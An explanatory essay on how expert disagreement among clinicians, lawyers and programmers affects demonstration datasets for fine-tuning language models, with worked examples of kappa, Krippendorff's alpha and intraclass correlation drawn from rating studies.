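# Whose Expertise a Demonstration Dataset Should Encode When Experts Disagree

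## Demonstration datasets and how agreement between experts is measured

A demonstration dataset is a set of prompts, each paired with an answer for a language model to imitate. Developers use these datasets in supervised fine-tuning, a training stage that follows pretraining. Pretraining teaches the model only to continue text, so it often fails to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with questions about Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

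It makes no difference who wrote the answer about Paris, but the writer matters a great deal when a prompt calls for clinical, legal or ethical judgment. Qualified people give incompatible answers to such prompts, and the developer still has to put something in the dataset.

In the notation of *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the dataset is a list of N pairs,

$$D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

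where x is a prompt and y the response to it. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to raise the probability of each y given its x. Developers usually leave the prompt itself out of the calculation, as Lambert explains, so the model learns to write answers and not to write users' questions. The pair contains no field for who wrote the answer, how sure the writer was, or what a colleague down the corridor would have written.

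People wrote most of the early demonstrations. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, a human-written set of about 10,000 examples could still match the best available. Since then, according to Lambert, answers generated by stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones, except on some of the hardest problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical mixture. Its developers often took answers from their own older models, added a small batch of targeted demonstrations for each principle they meant to reinforce later, and used human-written rubrics for some tasks. Expert judgment still influences these datasets, but often through a rubric or whatever shaped the older model.

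### A running example

In an invented case, a user writes that they would rather not be here and asks the assistant not to send them to a hotline. Three clinicians each write a model answer. Clinician A refers the user to crisis help at once, despite the request. Clinician B first keeps the user talking, believing that someone who feels brushed off will close the chat. Clinician C first states that the answer comes from an AI and not a professional. Suppose a dataset holds 100 such demonstrations for this message and close variants, each written by one clinician. Fifty follow A, 30 follow B and 20 follow C.

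The numbers have no source, but the three positions loosely resemble real ones. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to messages about mental health, then interviewed the psychiatrists, who did not write any answers themselves. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional.

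### Demonstrations, labels, ratings, preferences and rubrics

Experts supply several kinds of data to AI developers, and most of what researchers know about expert disagreement comes from kinds other than demonstrations.

| Kind of data | What the expert supplies | What clinician B might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A full answer to the prompt | A reply that keeps the user talking |
| Label | A category for an existing text | "Possible suicidal intent", attached to the user's message |
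| Rating | A score for one existing answer | 2 out of 5 for A's reply |
| Preference | A choice between two existing answers | C's reply over A's |
| Rubric | Criteria for scoring any answer to the prompt | "Asks what has happened before offering a referral", worth 5 points |

A demonstration gives the model a specific response to learn, while a preference shows only which of two responses is better. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong and the choice between them still useful for training. B's demonstration therefore shows what B would write, down to the opening sentence, while B's choice of C's reply over A's and the rating of 2 out of 5 do not. A rubric comes closer than either because it spells out what B is looking for, but many quite different replies could satisfy it.

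### Why disagreement between demonstrators stays out of sight

Developers rarely pay two experts to answer the same prompt, so most prompts have only one answer and nothing to compare it with. In the running example, two demonstrations drawn at random would take the same approach only about 37% of the time. A developer who opened the file could easily miss this disagreement, because they would see 100 competent replies to 100 slightly different messages.

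Labelling projects, by contrast, often collect several labels for each item and compare them. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed how the creators of text datasets control quality and concluded that agreement measures usually do not apply where people produce text. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, give the same warning and extend it to preferences.

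Even a second answer would not settle the matter, because two answers can differ without conflicting. The annotators behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, reviewed their apparent disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Two clinicians who share B's view might likewise open with different sentences and still agree. A and B do disagree, because a reply cannot both refer the user immediately and hold back the referral. A contested item is a prompt or case on which qualified experts give incompatible answers or judgments.

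Disagreement between demonstrators therefore has to be inferred, only loosely, from studies of ratings and labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 graduate students to judge the same AI responses in two ways, by scoring each response alone and by choosing between two. The students agreed about equally well in both formats, but they disagreed about different items. The overlap between the most disputed items in each format was only about a quarter. Since switching from scoring to choosing changed so much of what was disputed, switching from scoring to writing may well change it more. Rating studies can show that a profession is divided, and roughly how deeply, without showing which prompts its members would answer differently.

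### Four sources of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews earlier schemes for classifying disagreements, including one that divides them into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues identified five sources of disagreement from a review of 132 publications and from ten interviews. For demonstrations, it helps to separate four sources: error, missing information, one expert's inconsistency over time, and differences of framework or values. This is because each responds differently to the two usual remedies, more data and better instructions.

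Experts can appear to disagree when one of them has made an error, such as misreading the message or overlooking an instruction. *VariErr NLI* (2024) shows how much apparent disagreement can come from such errors. Its annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate, explained their labels, and checked their own work and then one another's. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they removed their own errors, and to 0.69 after the peer check. The second rise is harder to interpret, because a peer may reject a label that reflects a different reading rather than an error. Clearer instructions and checking prevent many errors, and more data dilutes the rest if they are random.

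Experts who share every principle may still disagree when information is missing. The user in the example does not say whether they are alone, whether they have a plan, or what happened the last time they called a hotline, and each clinician guesses differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines a large test in which physicians judge AI answers to medical questions. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. The whole effect, however, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adding experts cannot supply the missing facts, but fuller prompts can, and an instruction about what to assume can replace the clinicians' separate guesses. Real users also leave things out, so a dataset made only of well-specified prompts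 would omit the situation in which the model most needs an example.

Experts also disagree with themselves. A clinician may reply to the same case differently on different days without any change of principle. To detect this, a researcher has to give the same person the same case twice, and hardly anyone does. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a test, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language processing. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate passing inconsistency from stable differences over particular cases, because no physician in their data graded a case twice. They suspect that passing inconsistency is large, and point to pathologists who gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time when they reviewed borderline breast biopsies again. More data helps, since random variation tends to cancel out over many judgments, and better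 instructions probably help a little.

The remaining source of disagreement is experts' frameworks, the stable priorities and methods they use to judge, such as putting safety first. Jafari and colleagues trace a clinician's framework to professional, personal and cultural experience as well as formal guidelines. The psychiatrists in their study had a shared rubric and a 90-minute session to calibrate their scoring, but they still diverged in ways that the researchers, drawing on interviews, linked to different clinical philosophies. Adding another thousand clinicians would measure the split of 50, 30 and 20 more precisely but would not resolve it.

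Harvey and colleagues list better instructions as a remedy for subjectivity. This makes sense when a team knows what it wants to measure but has failed to say so. But an instruction to refer every such user at once would make B and C write like A, so the demonstrations would agree even though the clinicians still disagreed. Whoever wrote the instruction would have settled the question for them. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues against treating such differences as a defect. It proposes the term "human label variation" for disagreement that is genuine or subjective or that rests on several plausible views, and argues that it is information worth keeping.

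All four sources look the same in a finished dataset. A reply that holds back the referral could come from B's considered view of suicidal patients or from a misread instruction at the end of a long shift. A repeat test would help tell them apart. If a clinician holds back the referral again a month later, the cause is probably stable, although it could still be a persistent misunderstanding.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

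Where several experts have judged the same items, raw agreement is the simplest measure. It is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict,

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items judged alike}}{\text{all items}}$$

and it flatters the raters, because two people who approve most things will often coincide by luck. Kappa, in the version that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

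Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Take two clinicians who each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or not. They agree on 74 of them, and each approves 70. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

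$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = \frac{0.16}{0.42} \approx 0.38$$

The clinicians' 74% agreement is only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This result depends heavily on how often they approve. With the same 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician approved 50% of the time, and just below zero if each approved 85% of the time.

For this reason Klie and colleagues advise against reporting raw agreement alone, but people still do it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that the published agreement for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for training on human feedback, was 72–77% with no correction for chance. If labellers choosing between two answers would agree half the time by chance, that range corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.44 to 0.54.

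Several relatives of kappa deal with more complicated data. Weighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters, gaps in the data and almost any kind of scale. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Researchers commonly distrust data with an alpha below 0.67.

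For scores on a scale, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. In the form that most often appears in studies of experts, ICC(2,1), the formula is

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The first term is the variance between items, the second is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and the residual is everything else, including error and disputes over particular cases. An ordinary correlation ignores differences in strictness, so two clinicians whose scores always differ by exactly one point correlate perfectly even though they never agree. That gap lowers the ICC. By a common convention, which Jafari and colleagues follow, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59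 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything higher is excellent.

Studies often also report a second, larger figure, ICC(2,k), which measures the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. Its formula divides the rater and residual variances by k. Suppose the three variances are 1, 1 and 2. The ICC is 0.25 for a single rater and 1/(1 + 3/3), or 0.50, for the average of three raters. The result moves from poor to fair even though no scores have changed. The first figure is the appropriate measure of whether experts agree with one another.

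Low and negative values of the ICC and alpha are also hard to interpret, because both depend on how much the items vary. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how AI models behaved over a long series of conversations. Alpha was nominally negative for the four models on which the raters agreed most, because those models' behaviour hardly changed. A negative alpha can also result from consistent disagreement between raters. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, every actual pair of scores differs, while scores drawn at random from the common pool would match about half the time. Observed disagreement is then twice the chance level, and alpha is −1. Jafari and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern when their psychiatrists scored how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. Distinguishing the two cases requires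 looking at the raw scores as well as the coefficient.

A coefficient also does not identify the source of a disagreement. The kappa of 0.38 in the worked case could come from carelessness, from prompts with too little detail, from clinicians who waver, or from two firm and opposed views of good care. Harvey and colleagues stress that even when agreement is high, raters may agree because they share a mistaken assumption. They can also agree because of how the developer recruited them. A panel of only clinicians who think like A, asked to rate a mixed batch of replies to the distressed user, could produce a kappa close to 1 whatever the rest of the profession believes.

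## How far clinicians disagree about a good answer

Clinicians often disagree about patients they have examined themselves. In the trials reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians separately interviewed each patient and diagnosed them using the new edition of the American psychiatric manual. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression, and it fell below 0.40 for nine of the 23 diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on borderline cases. The researchers deliberately chose difficult specimens, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a digest from a US health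 agency, so everyday disagreement may be lower.

A clinician judging an AI's reply to a stranger's message has less information than one with a patient in the room. Nearly all the evidence on how well clinicians agree on a good answer comes from ratings of AI replies, although in a few studies clinicians wrote some of the replies.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages about conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four AI models answered 90 messages each. The three psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored every one from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. In the 90-minute calibration session beforehand, they had scored practice examples and discussed where their scores differed.

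| Factor | ICC (single rater) | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
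| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is in the poor range, and averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises none of them above fair. The ICC across all factors is 0.269.

The psychiatrists' scores differed less than these coefficients might suggest. Most replies were decent, which leaves little real variation in quality for an ICC to detect. Jafari and colleagues also calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the scores from their mean, which was roughly half a point. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, and 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67, so the psychiatrists were about a point apart on a typical reply.

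The psychiatrists disagreed much more about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI and advises professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including all but seven of the 170 that A scored 4. This steady gap between A and C, which averaged 1.69 points, is the more likely cause of the negative alpha. Jafari and colleagues read the alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but the ICC, though tiny, is positive.

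In the interviews, A accepted a reply's boundaries if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The rubric allowed either standard. A score of 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that refers the user to a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Better wording would probably have brought the scores closer together, but someone would first have had to settle the disagreement between A and C over whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI.

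The paper's treatment of harm is less reliable, because Jafari and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of the scale. In the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. In the results, they take high scores to mean more harm, and conclude that C, who gave the highest scores, saw the replies as more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other two did. The rubric is almost certainly correct, because the psychiatrists had it on screen while they scored, and if high scores meant more harm, all three would have judged the typical reply gravely dangerous.

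If so, C was the most lenient of the three on the two harm factors and B the strictest, even though C's average on the six quality factors was only 3.27, against 4.14 for A. C was therefore strict about what a reply should contain but lenient about the harm it might do, and Jafari and colleagues' account of C does not explain this combination.

They also state that replies about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other kind. But in their table, replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations score slightly higher, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.602 against 0.598 for suicide. ADHD is lowest, at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only 0.14 of a point, and each figure is based on 36 replies. There is some support for the broader claim that disagreement grows with the stakes, since seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned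 suicide or self-harm. However, disagreement did not rise steadily with severity, as the psychiatrists disagreed most about high-severity messages, less about low-severity ones, and least about moderate ones.

### The three frameworks

The frameworks that Jafari and colleagues drew from the interviews help explain the scores. A, who put safety first, accepted a reply that avoided harm even if it did little therapeutic good. B, who cared about engagement, counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C stressed that the same reply might suit one community and be wrong for another because of cultural context, and that an AI with no information about a user's circumstances should at least state its limits.

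Jafari and colleagues consider all three positions defensible within psychiatry. The positions do not seem to follow obviously from training, since A and B describe their theoretical orientation in the same terms, and A and C both specialise in children and adolescents.

The interviews make carelessness an unlikely explanation for the larger gaps, but they are weaker evidence that different frameworks explain them. Only one person represents each framework, so the study can't distinguish the influence of a school of thought from an individual's habits. The interviews also took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have found principled reasons for scores they gave by instinct. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that trained psychiatrists with a shared rubric can disagree this much, but finding out how common that is would require testing other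 panels.

### Sixty thousand judgments from HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas had far more data and reached a different conclusion. They analysed HealthBench, a medical benchmark for AI that contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a particular AI reply met a particular criterion. The benchmark has 34 criteria, and each case pairs one reply with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

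The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the observed disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. That is slightly better than the psychiatrists' kappa.

The studies differ more in where the disagreement came from. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels and the criterion's identity for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. They also call the 2.4% an ICC, but it shows only that the physicians were about equally strict, whereas a low ICC in the psychiatrists' study shows that the psychiatrists disagreed. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

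The 81.8% includes more than disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas come close to reading it as pure disagreement. Their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained part also includes differences between replies, where both physicians agree that one reply meets the criterion and another does not. The rate at which physicians split allows a rough correction. With yes-or-no labels, the variance between two physicians judging the same case is half that rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. On that estimate, about 60% of all the variation is disagreement over particular cases, and about 20% is real differences between replies.

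Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. None of the 300 possible pairs of medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A classifier working from a numerical summary of the full text predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

Missing information was the clearest clue to why the graders disagreed. Physicians had tagged some of the prompts in a separate exercise. The graders split on 28.0% of cases tagged as missing context or ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases where the prompt was clear. Where only the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as for clear prompts.

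Physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can agree that a good reply admits it. But when a user leaves out their age or their other medicines, one physician may want the AI to ask, while another may want it to answer based on the most likely assumption. Criteria about seeking context produced the most splits, at 30.0%, followed by criteria about emergency referrals, at 25.8%. Physicians who graded replies for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, showed substantial agreement overall, but they tended to disagree about plausible replies that left something unstated, such as when to seek emergency care or which medicines to avoid.

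### Why both findings can be right

Jafari and colleagues trace disagreement to the people doing the rating, while Borgohain and Mariathas found that the person made almost no difference. Both findings can be true, because the 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are stricter than others overall.

Suppose clinicians A and B from the running example judge the same 100 replies to the distressed user. Fifty refer the user to crisis help at once, and 50 keep the user talking. A accepts all of the first kind and none of the second, and B does the reverse. They disagree about every reply, but because each accepts half, an analysis like the one for HealthBench would find that the clinician's identity explains none of the variation. It would count their whole disagreement as unexplained variation, along with careless errors and passing moods.

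Psychiatrist C's scores are a real example of this. They were 1.69 points below A's on boundaries and almost half a point above A's on both harm factors. Averaged over all eight factors, the gap shrinks to 0.55.

When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, the share of the variation they had credited to the criteria fell by half. That would put stable differences of this sort at around 8% of the variation, more than three times the effect of general strictness. This is the closest thing to evidence of frameworks in the HealthBench data, but it is modest, and the unexplained share did not change. The analysis would still miss a framework that works at a finer grain, for instance by treating a teenager's message differently from an adult's. These data also cannot separate plain inconsistency from stable differences.

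HealthBench's design makes factions among physicians hard to see. Only two physicians graded the reply in 94.1% of cases, so any disagreement in those cases is a tie. Jafari and colleagues had the same three psychiatrists score everything, so they could compare each psychiatrist's full set of scores and then ask each one to explain theirs. They could describe these three closely, but they could not say how many other psychiatrists resemble them.

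The psychiatrists' task also left more room for personal standards. They rated replies on a five-point scale for qualities such as empathy, while HealthBench physicians decided whether a reply met one stated criterion. The subject probably matters as well. Clinicians may disagree more about how an AI should talk to a suicidal person than about a sore throat, and general and internal medicine make up about 41% of the HealthBench prompts. HealthBench found no reliable difference between specialties, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although a language model assigned the specialties.

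Missing information and differing frameworks can also both contribute to the same disagreement. Psychiatrist B told the interviewers that raters have to picture the person receiving the reply, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." The psychiatrists saw only a single message, sometimes a deliberately vague one, and HealthBench physicians split most under that condition. C's framework is largely a policy for this situation. C wants the AI to state its limits every time because it cannot determine whether a user is isolated or has anyone to turn to. If the message had included those facts, C might have scored replies more like A did. A developer could test this by giving the same clinicians each message twice, once alone and once with a short history, but neither study did so.

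### Where clinicians agree more

Agreement can be higher when the question has a checkable answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to clinical questions as correct or incorrect. Their average kappa was 0.61, well above the rough figure for HealthBench.

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored diagnoses and prescriptions, with ICCs of 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of their scores. For a single rater, the equivalent range is roughly 0.37 to 0.76, which is still higher than any agreement the psychiatrists reached. The experts agreed most on diagnosis and least on advice about how to take the medicine.

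Clinicians can disagree even when the subject is technical. For *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six senior British diabetes specialists to rate replies to patients' questions about their glucose readings. The specialists had guidelines and numbers to check the replies against, but their single-rater ICC for clinical accuracy was 0.087, the lowest of any quality they scored, compared with 0.324 for empathy. Serious errors were rare, so the ICC for accuracy may have been low partly because most replies were accurate enough that there was little difference to rate.

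### When clinicians write the replies

Guo and colleagues also provide rare evidence on replies that clinicians wrote themselves. Each specialist first answered 24 questions as they would to a patient, then rated a mix of colleagues' and an AI's replies without knowing which were which. The specialists' replies are very close to what a demonstration dataset would contain.

The specialists preferred the AI's replies, scoring them 4.37 on average and their colleagues' 3.58. They also seemed to agree less about their colleagues' replies (single-rater ICC 0.045) than about the AI's (0.154), although with so few raters the difference could easily be chance. In the study of Chinese medicine, experts also mostly agreed less about doctors' answers than about AI ones. For prescriptions, agreement was 0.668 for the doctors' answers and 0.903 for the AI's.

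An ICC of 0.045 means that one specialist's score barely predicts another's score for the same reply. A developer who hired a single diabetes specialist to pick the best of these replies as demonstrations would get mostly that specialist's taste. But Guo and colleagues had only one clinician answer each question about each case, so they did not measure how much clinicians' written answers differ. Two specialists who scored a reply differently might still have written much the same advice.

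According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped improve how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, and some rated responses from different models. The raters agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability.

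That range corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if each rater called half the responses desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each approved 80%. OpenAI published neither the approval rate nor a kappa, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains only scores assigned by AI graders. The test conversations were deliberately hard, which probably kept the approval rate away from the extremes and kappa towards the upper range. In the German study, correcting for chance mattered even though physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers. The gap between percentage agreement and kappa was widest for the two AI models that gave the fewest correct answers.

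A percentage also doesn't show who disagreed with whom. Agreement of 75% could mean that everyone is unsure about the same difficult quarter of the responses, or that a small group of clinicians consistently rejects what the rest accept. A developer would want to handle these cases very differently.

Even a corrected figure would measure only what clinicians accept. Clinician B might well mark A's immediate referral as desirable, since it is safe and well meant, but never write such a response. Two clinicians could therefore agree on every rating and still write conflicting demonstrations. OpenAI had both clinicians' ideal responses and written guides to desired behaviour, but it did not publish how much the responses differed.

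## How far lawyers, programmers and ethicists disagree

The evidence on other professions comes from more varied tasks than the evidence on medicine. Lawyers have marked passages in court documents and approved one another's grading criteria, software maintainers have accepted or rejected changes to code, and philosophers have answered surveys and written rubrics. Only one small exercise had experts write the kind of answers that a demonstration dataset contains.

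### Lawyers

Lawyers can disagree before they reach any question of law, because they first have to decide which facts matter. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Both had worked at the court, helped to develop the instructions and practised on ten other cases. The lawyers predicted the outcome for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a government had allegedly breached, and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

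Kappa, calculated word by word, averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, passing 0.4 in only 13 pairs. On average, one lawyer highlighted 485 words of a 2,764-word statement of facts and the other highlighted 373. At those rates, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they had only about 150 highlighted words in common. Comparing word by word is a strict test, since two lawyers who mark the same event but highlight different amounts of the sentence count as partly disagreeing.

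Xu and colleagues divided the possible causes of disagreement into those related to the documents and those related to the lawyers. The first group includes rules that allow several readings, unclear summaries of the facts by court staff, and missing information about what the applicant alleged. The lawyers may also disagree because of carelessness, personal background or change over time, which includes change in the law. Medical knowledge changes too, but a single court ruling can immediately make a correct legal demonstration wrong.

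They then checked whether features linked to some of these causes went with lower agreement.

| Feature of the case or allegation | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary allegation, missing from the court's database | 0.278 | 0.086 |
| Allegation under Article 6, the right to a fair trial | 0.260 | 0.150 |
| Split vote among the judges | 0.218 | 0.344 |
| Place on the court's annual list of key cases | 0.242 | 0.249 |

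The lawyers said they needed to know whether an allegation was the applicant's main complaint and which of the many parts of Article 6 it concerned. Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came mainly from missing information of this kind, but their figures support only a weaker claim. Agreement was close to zero on subsidiary allegations, but it averaged only 0.278 on the others, so leaving out the subsidiary ones would barely have raised the overall figure of 0.24.

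The lawyers agreed more on cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled in the meantime, but the cases dated from 2019 to 2022, which left little time for that. A more important reason may be that judges vote on the outcome, while the lawyers were marking facts. Two lawyers can agree on which facts matter but disagree about what conclusion they support. In at least one case in the study, the lawyers agreed relatively closely on the facts but made different predictions. Writing a legal opinion involves both choosing the relevant facts and drawing a conclusion from them, so two lawyers' demonstrations could differ at either step.

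Legal systems are built on the assumption that competent lawyers will disagree. In a human rights case, one lawyer argues that the government broke the convention and another argues that it did not, and both may do excellent work. A dataset that included both arguments as answers to the same question would contain a contradiction, although identifying the lawyer's client in each prompt would remove much of it.

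Naming the client does not help when the law itself is unclear. The drafters of the European convention deliberately kept it abstract so that it would fit many situations. Even ordinary words can be hard to interpret. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for import duty. The same difficulty arises in tasks that look clerical. For *Annotators-in-the-loop*, Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023) asked nine Italian lawyers to divide court judgments into five parts, such as the claims, the reasoning and the decision. The group needed three meetings to revise the instructions, partly because judges often announce a decision in the middle of the reasoning.

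Lawyers also belong to rival schools of interpretation. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) uses the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's distinction between two styles of judging. A judge in the "formal" style applies the rule as written and leaves policy to the legislature, while a judge in the "grand" style asks which reading makes sense given its social, political and economic consequences. By the conventional account, the grand style prevailed in the United States before the Civil War, the formal style from then until the First World War, the grand style again for much of the twentieth century, and the formal style today. Demonstrations by leading American lawyers in 1950 would therefore have taught a model a different idea of good legal reasoning than demonstrations by leading lawyers today.

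Four senior law students labelled paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither. After weeks of discussion and a revised codebook, they reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.63, just below the usual threshold of 0.67. They only had to recognise each style, so two students who disagreed about which was better could still have given every paragraph the same label.

### Approving a colleague's criteria

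Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals in law and finance to write 1,100 realistic questions, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. Other experts who reviewed the rubrics endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. *PRBench* gives no separate figure for law.

The reviewers had an easier task than the two human rights lawyers. They judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and a lawyer can approve a criterion that they would not have thought of themselves. They did not have to say what they would have added or whether they would have given the criterion the same weight. A second expert had also reviewed and edited the rubrics beforehand, which probably removed many of the criteria that a colleague would dispute.

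Suppose there are 40 sound points to make about a legal question, and two lawyers each write a rubric that covers 17 of them, the median for PRBench's legal questions. If they chose at random, they would share only about seven points, yet each would approve all 17 of the other's criteria. Real lawyers would overlap more, because they would both include the most important points, but approval would still make their rubrics look more similar than they were, as it can with clinicians' replies.

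Kappa cannot correct for this, because whoever writes a rubric implicitly approves every criterion in it. If a second person approves 93.9% of the criteria, the agreement expected by chance is also 93.9%, so kappa is zero however good the criteria are.

Akyürek and colleagues also had pairs of experts independently judge whether AI answers to 101 of the questions met each criterion. The pairs' average kappa was 0.589, even though someone else had already decided what a good answer should contain.

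### Programmers

A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request (PR), and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied these decisions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without being told which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human changes, long enough ago that the code had since changed.

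The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, though the sample was so small that the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. Most of the human changes were at least close to acceptable, and on average the maintainers judged them to be about 90% of the way there. METR suggests that the remaining gap is partly a matter of personal judgment.

The study's set-up may have caused some of the rejections. The maintainers were working with old versions of the code, without their usual automated checks, and a project's standards can change after it merges something. Other features probably raised the acceptance rate. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes.

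Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the 68% also doesn't measure agreement between two reviewers. When a maintainer rejected code that the project had once accepted, they may have disagreed with a colleague, standards may have changed, or they may have changed their mind. To tell these apart, several maintainers would have to review the same new change, and then review it again.

Programmers can settle some disputes by running the code. If two of them disagree about whether a change fixes a bug, they can write a test that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed. A test like this can't show whether a function has a clear name, whether the code follows the project's conventions, or whether a clever short solution is better than a plain long one.

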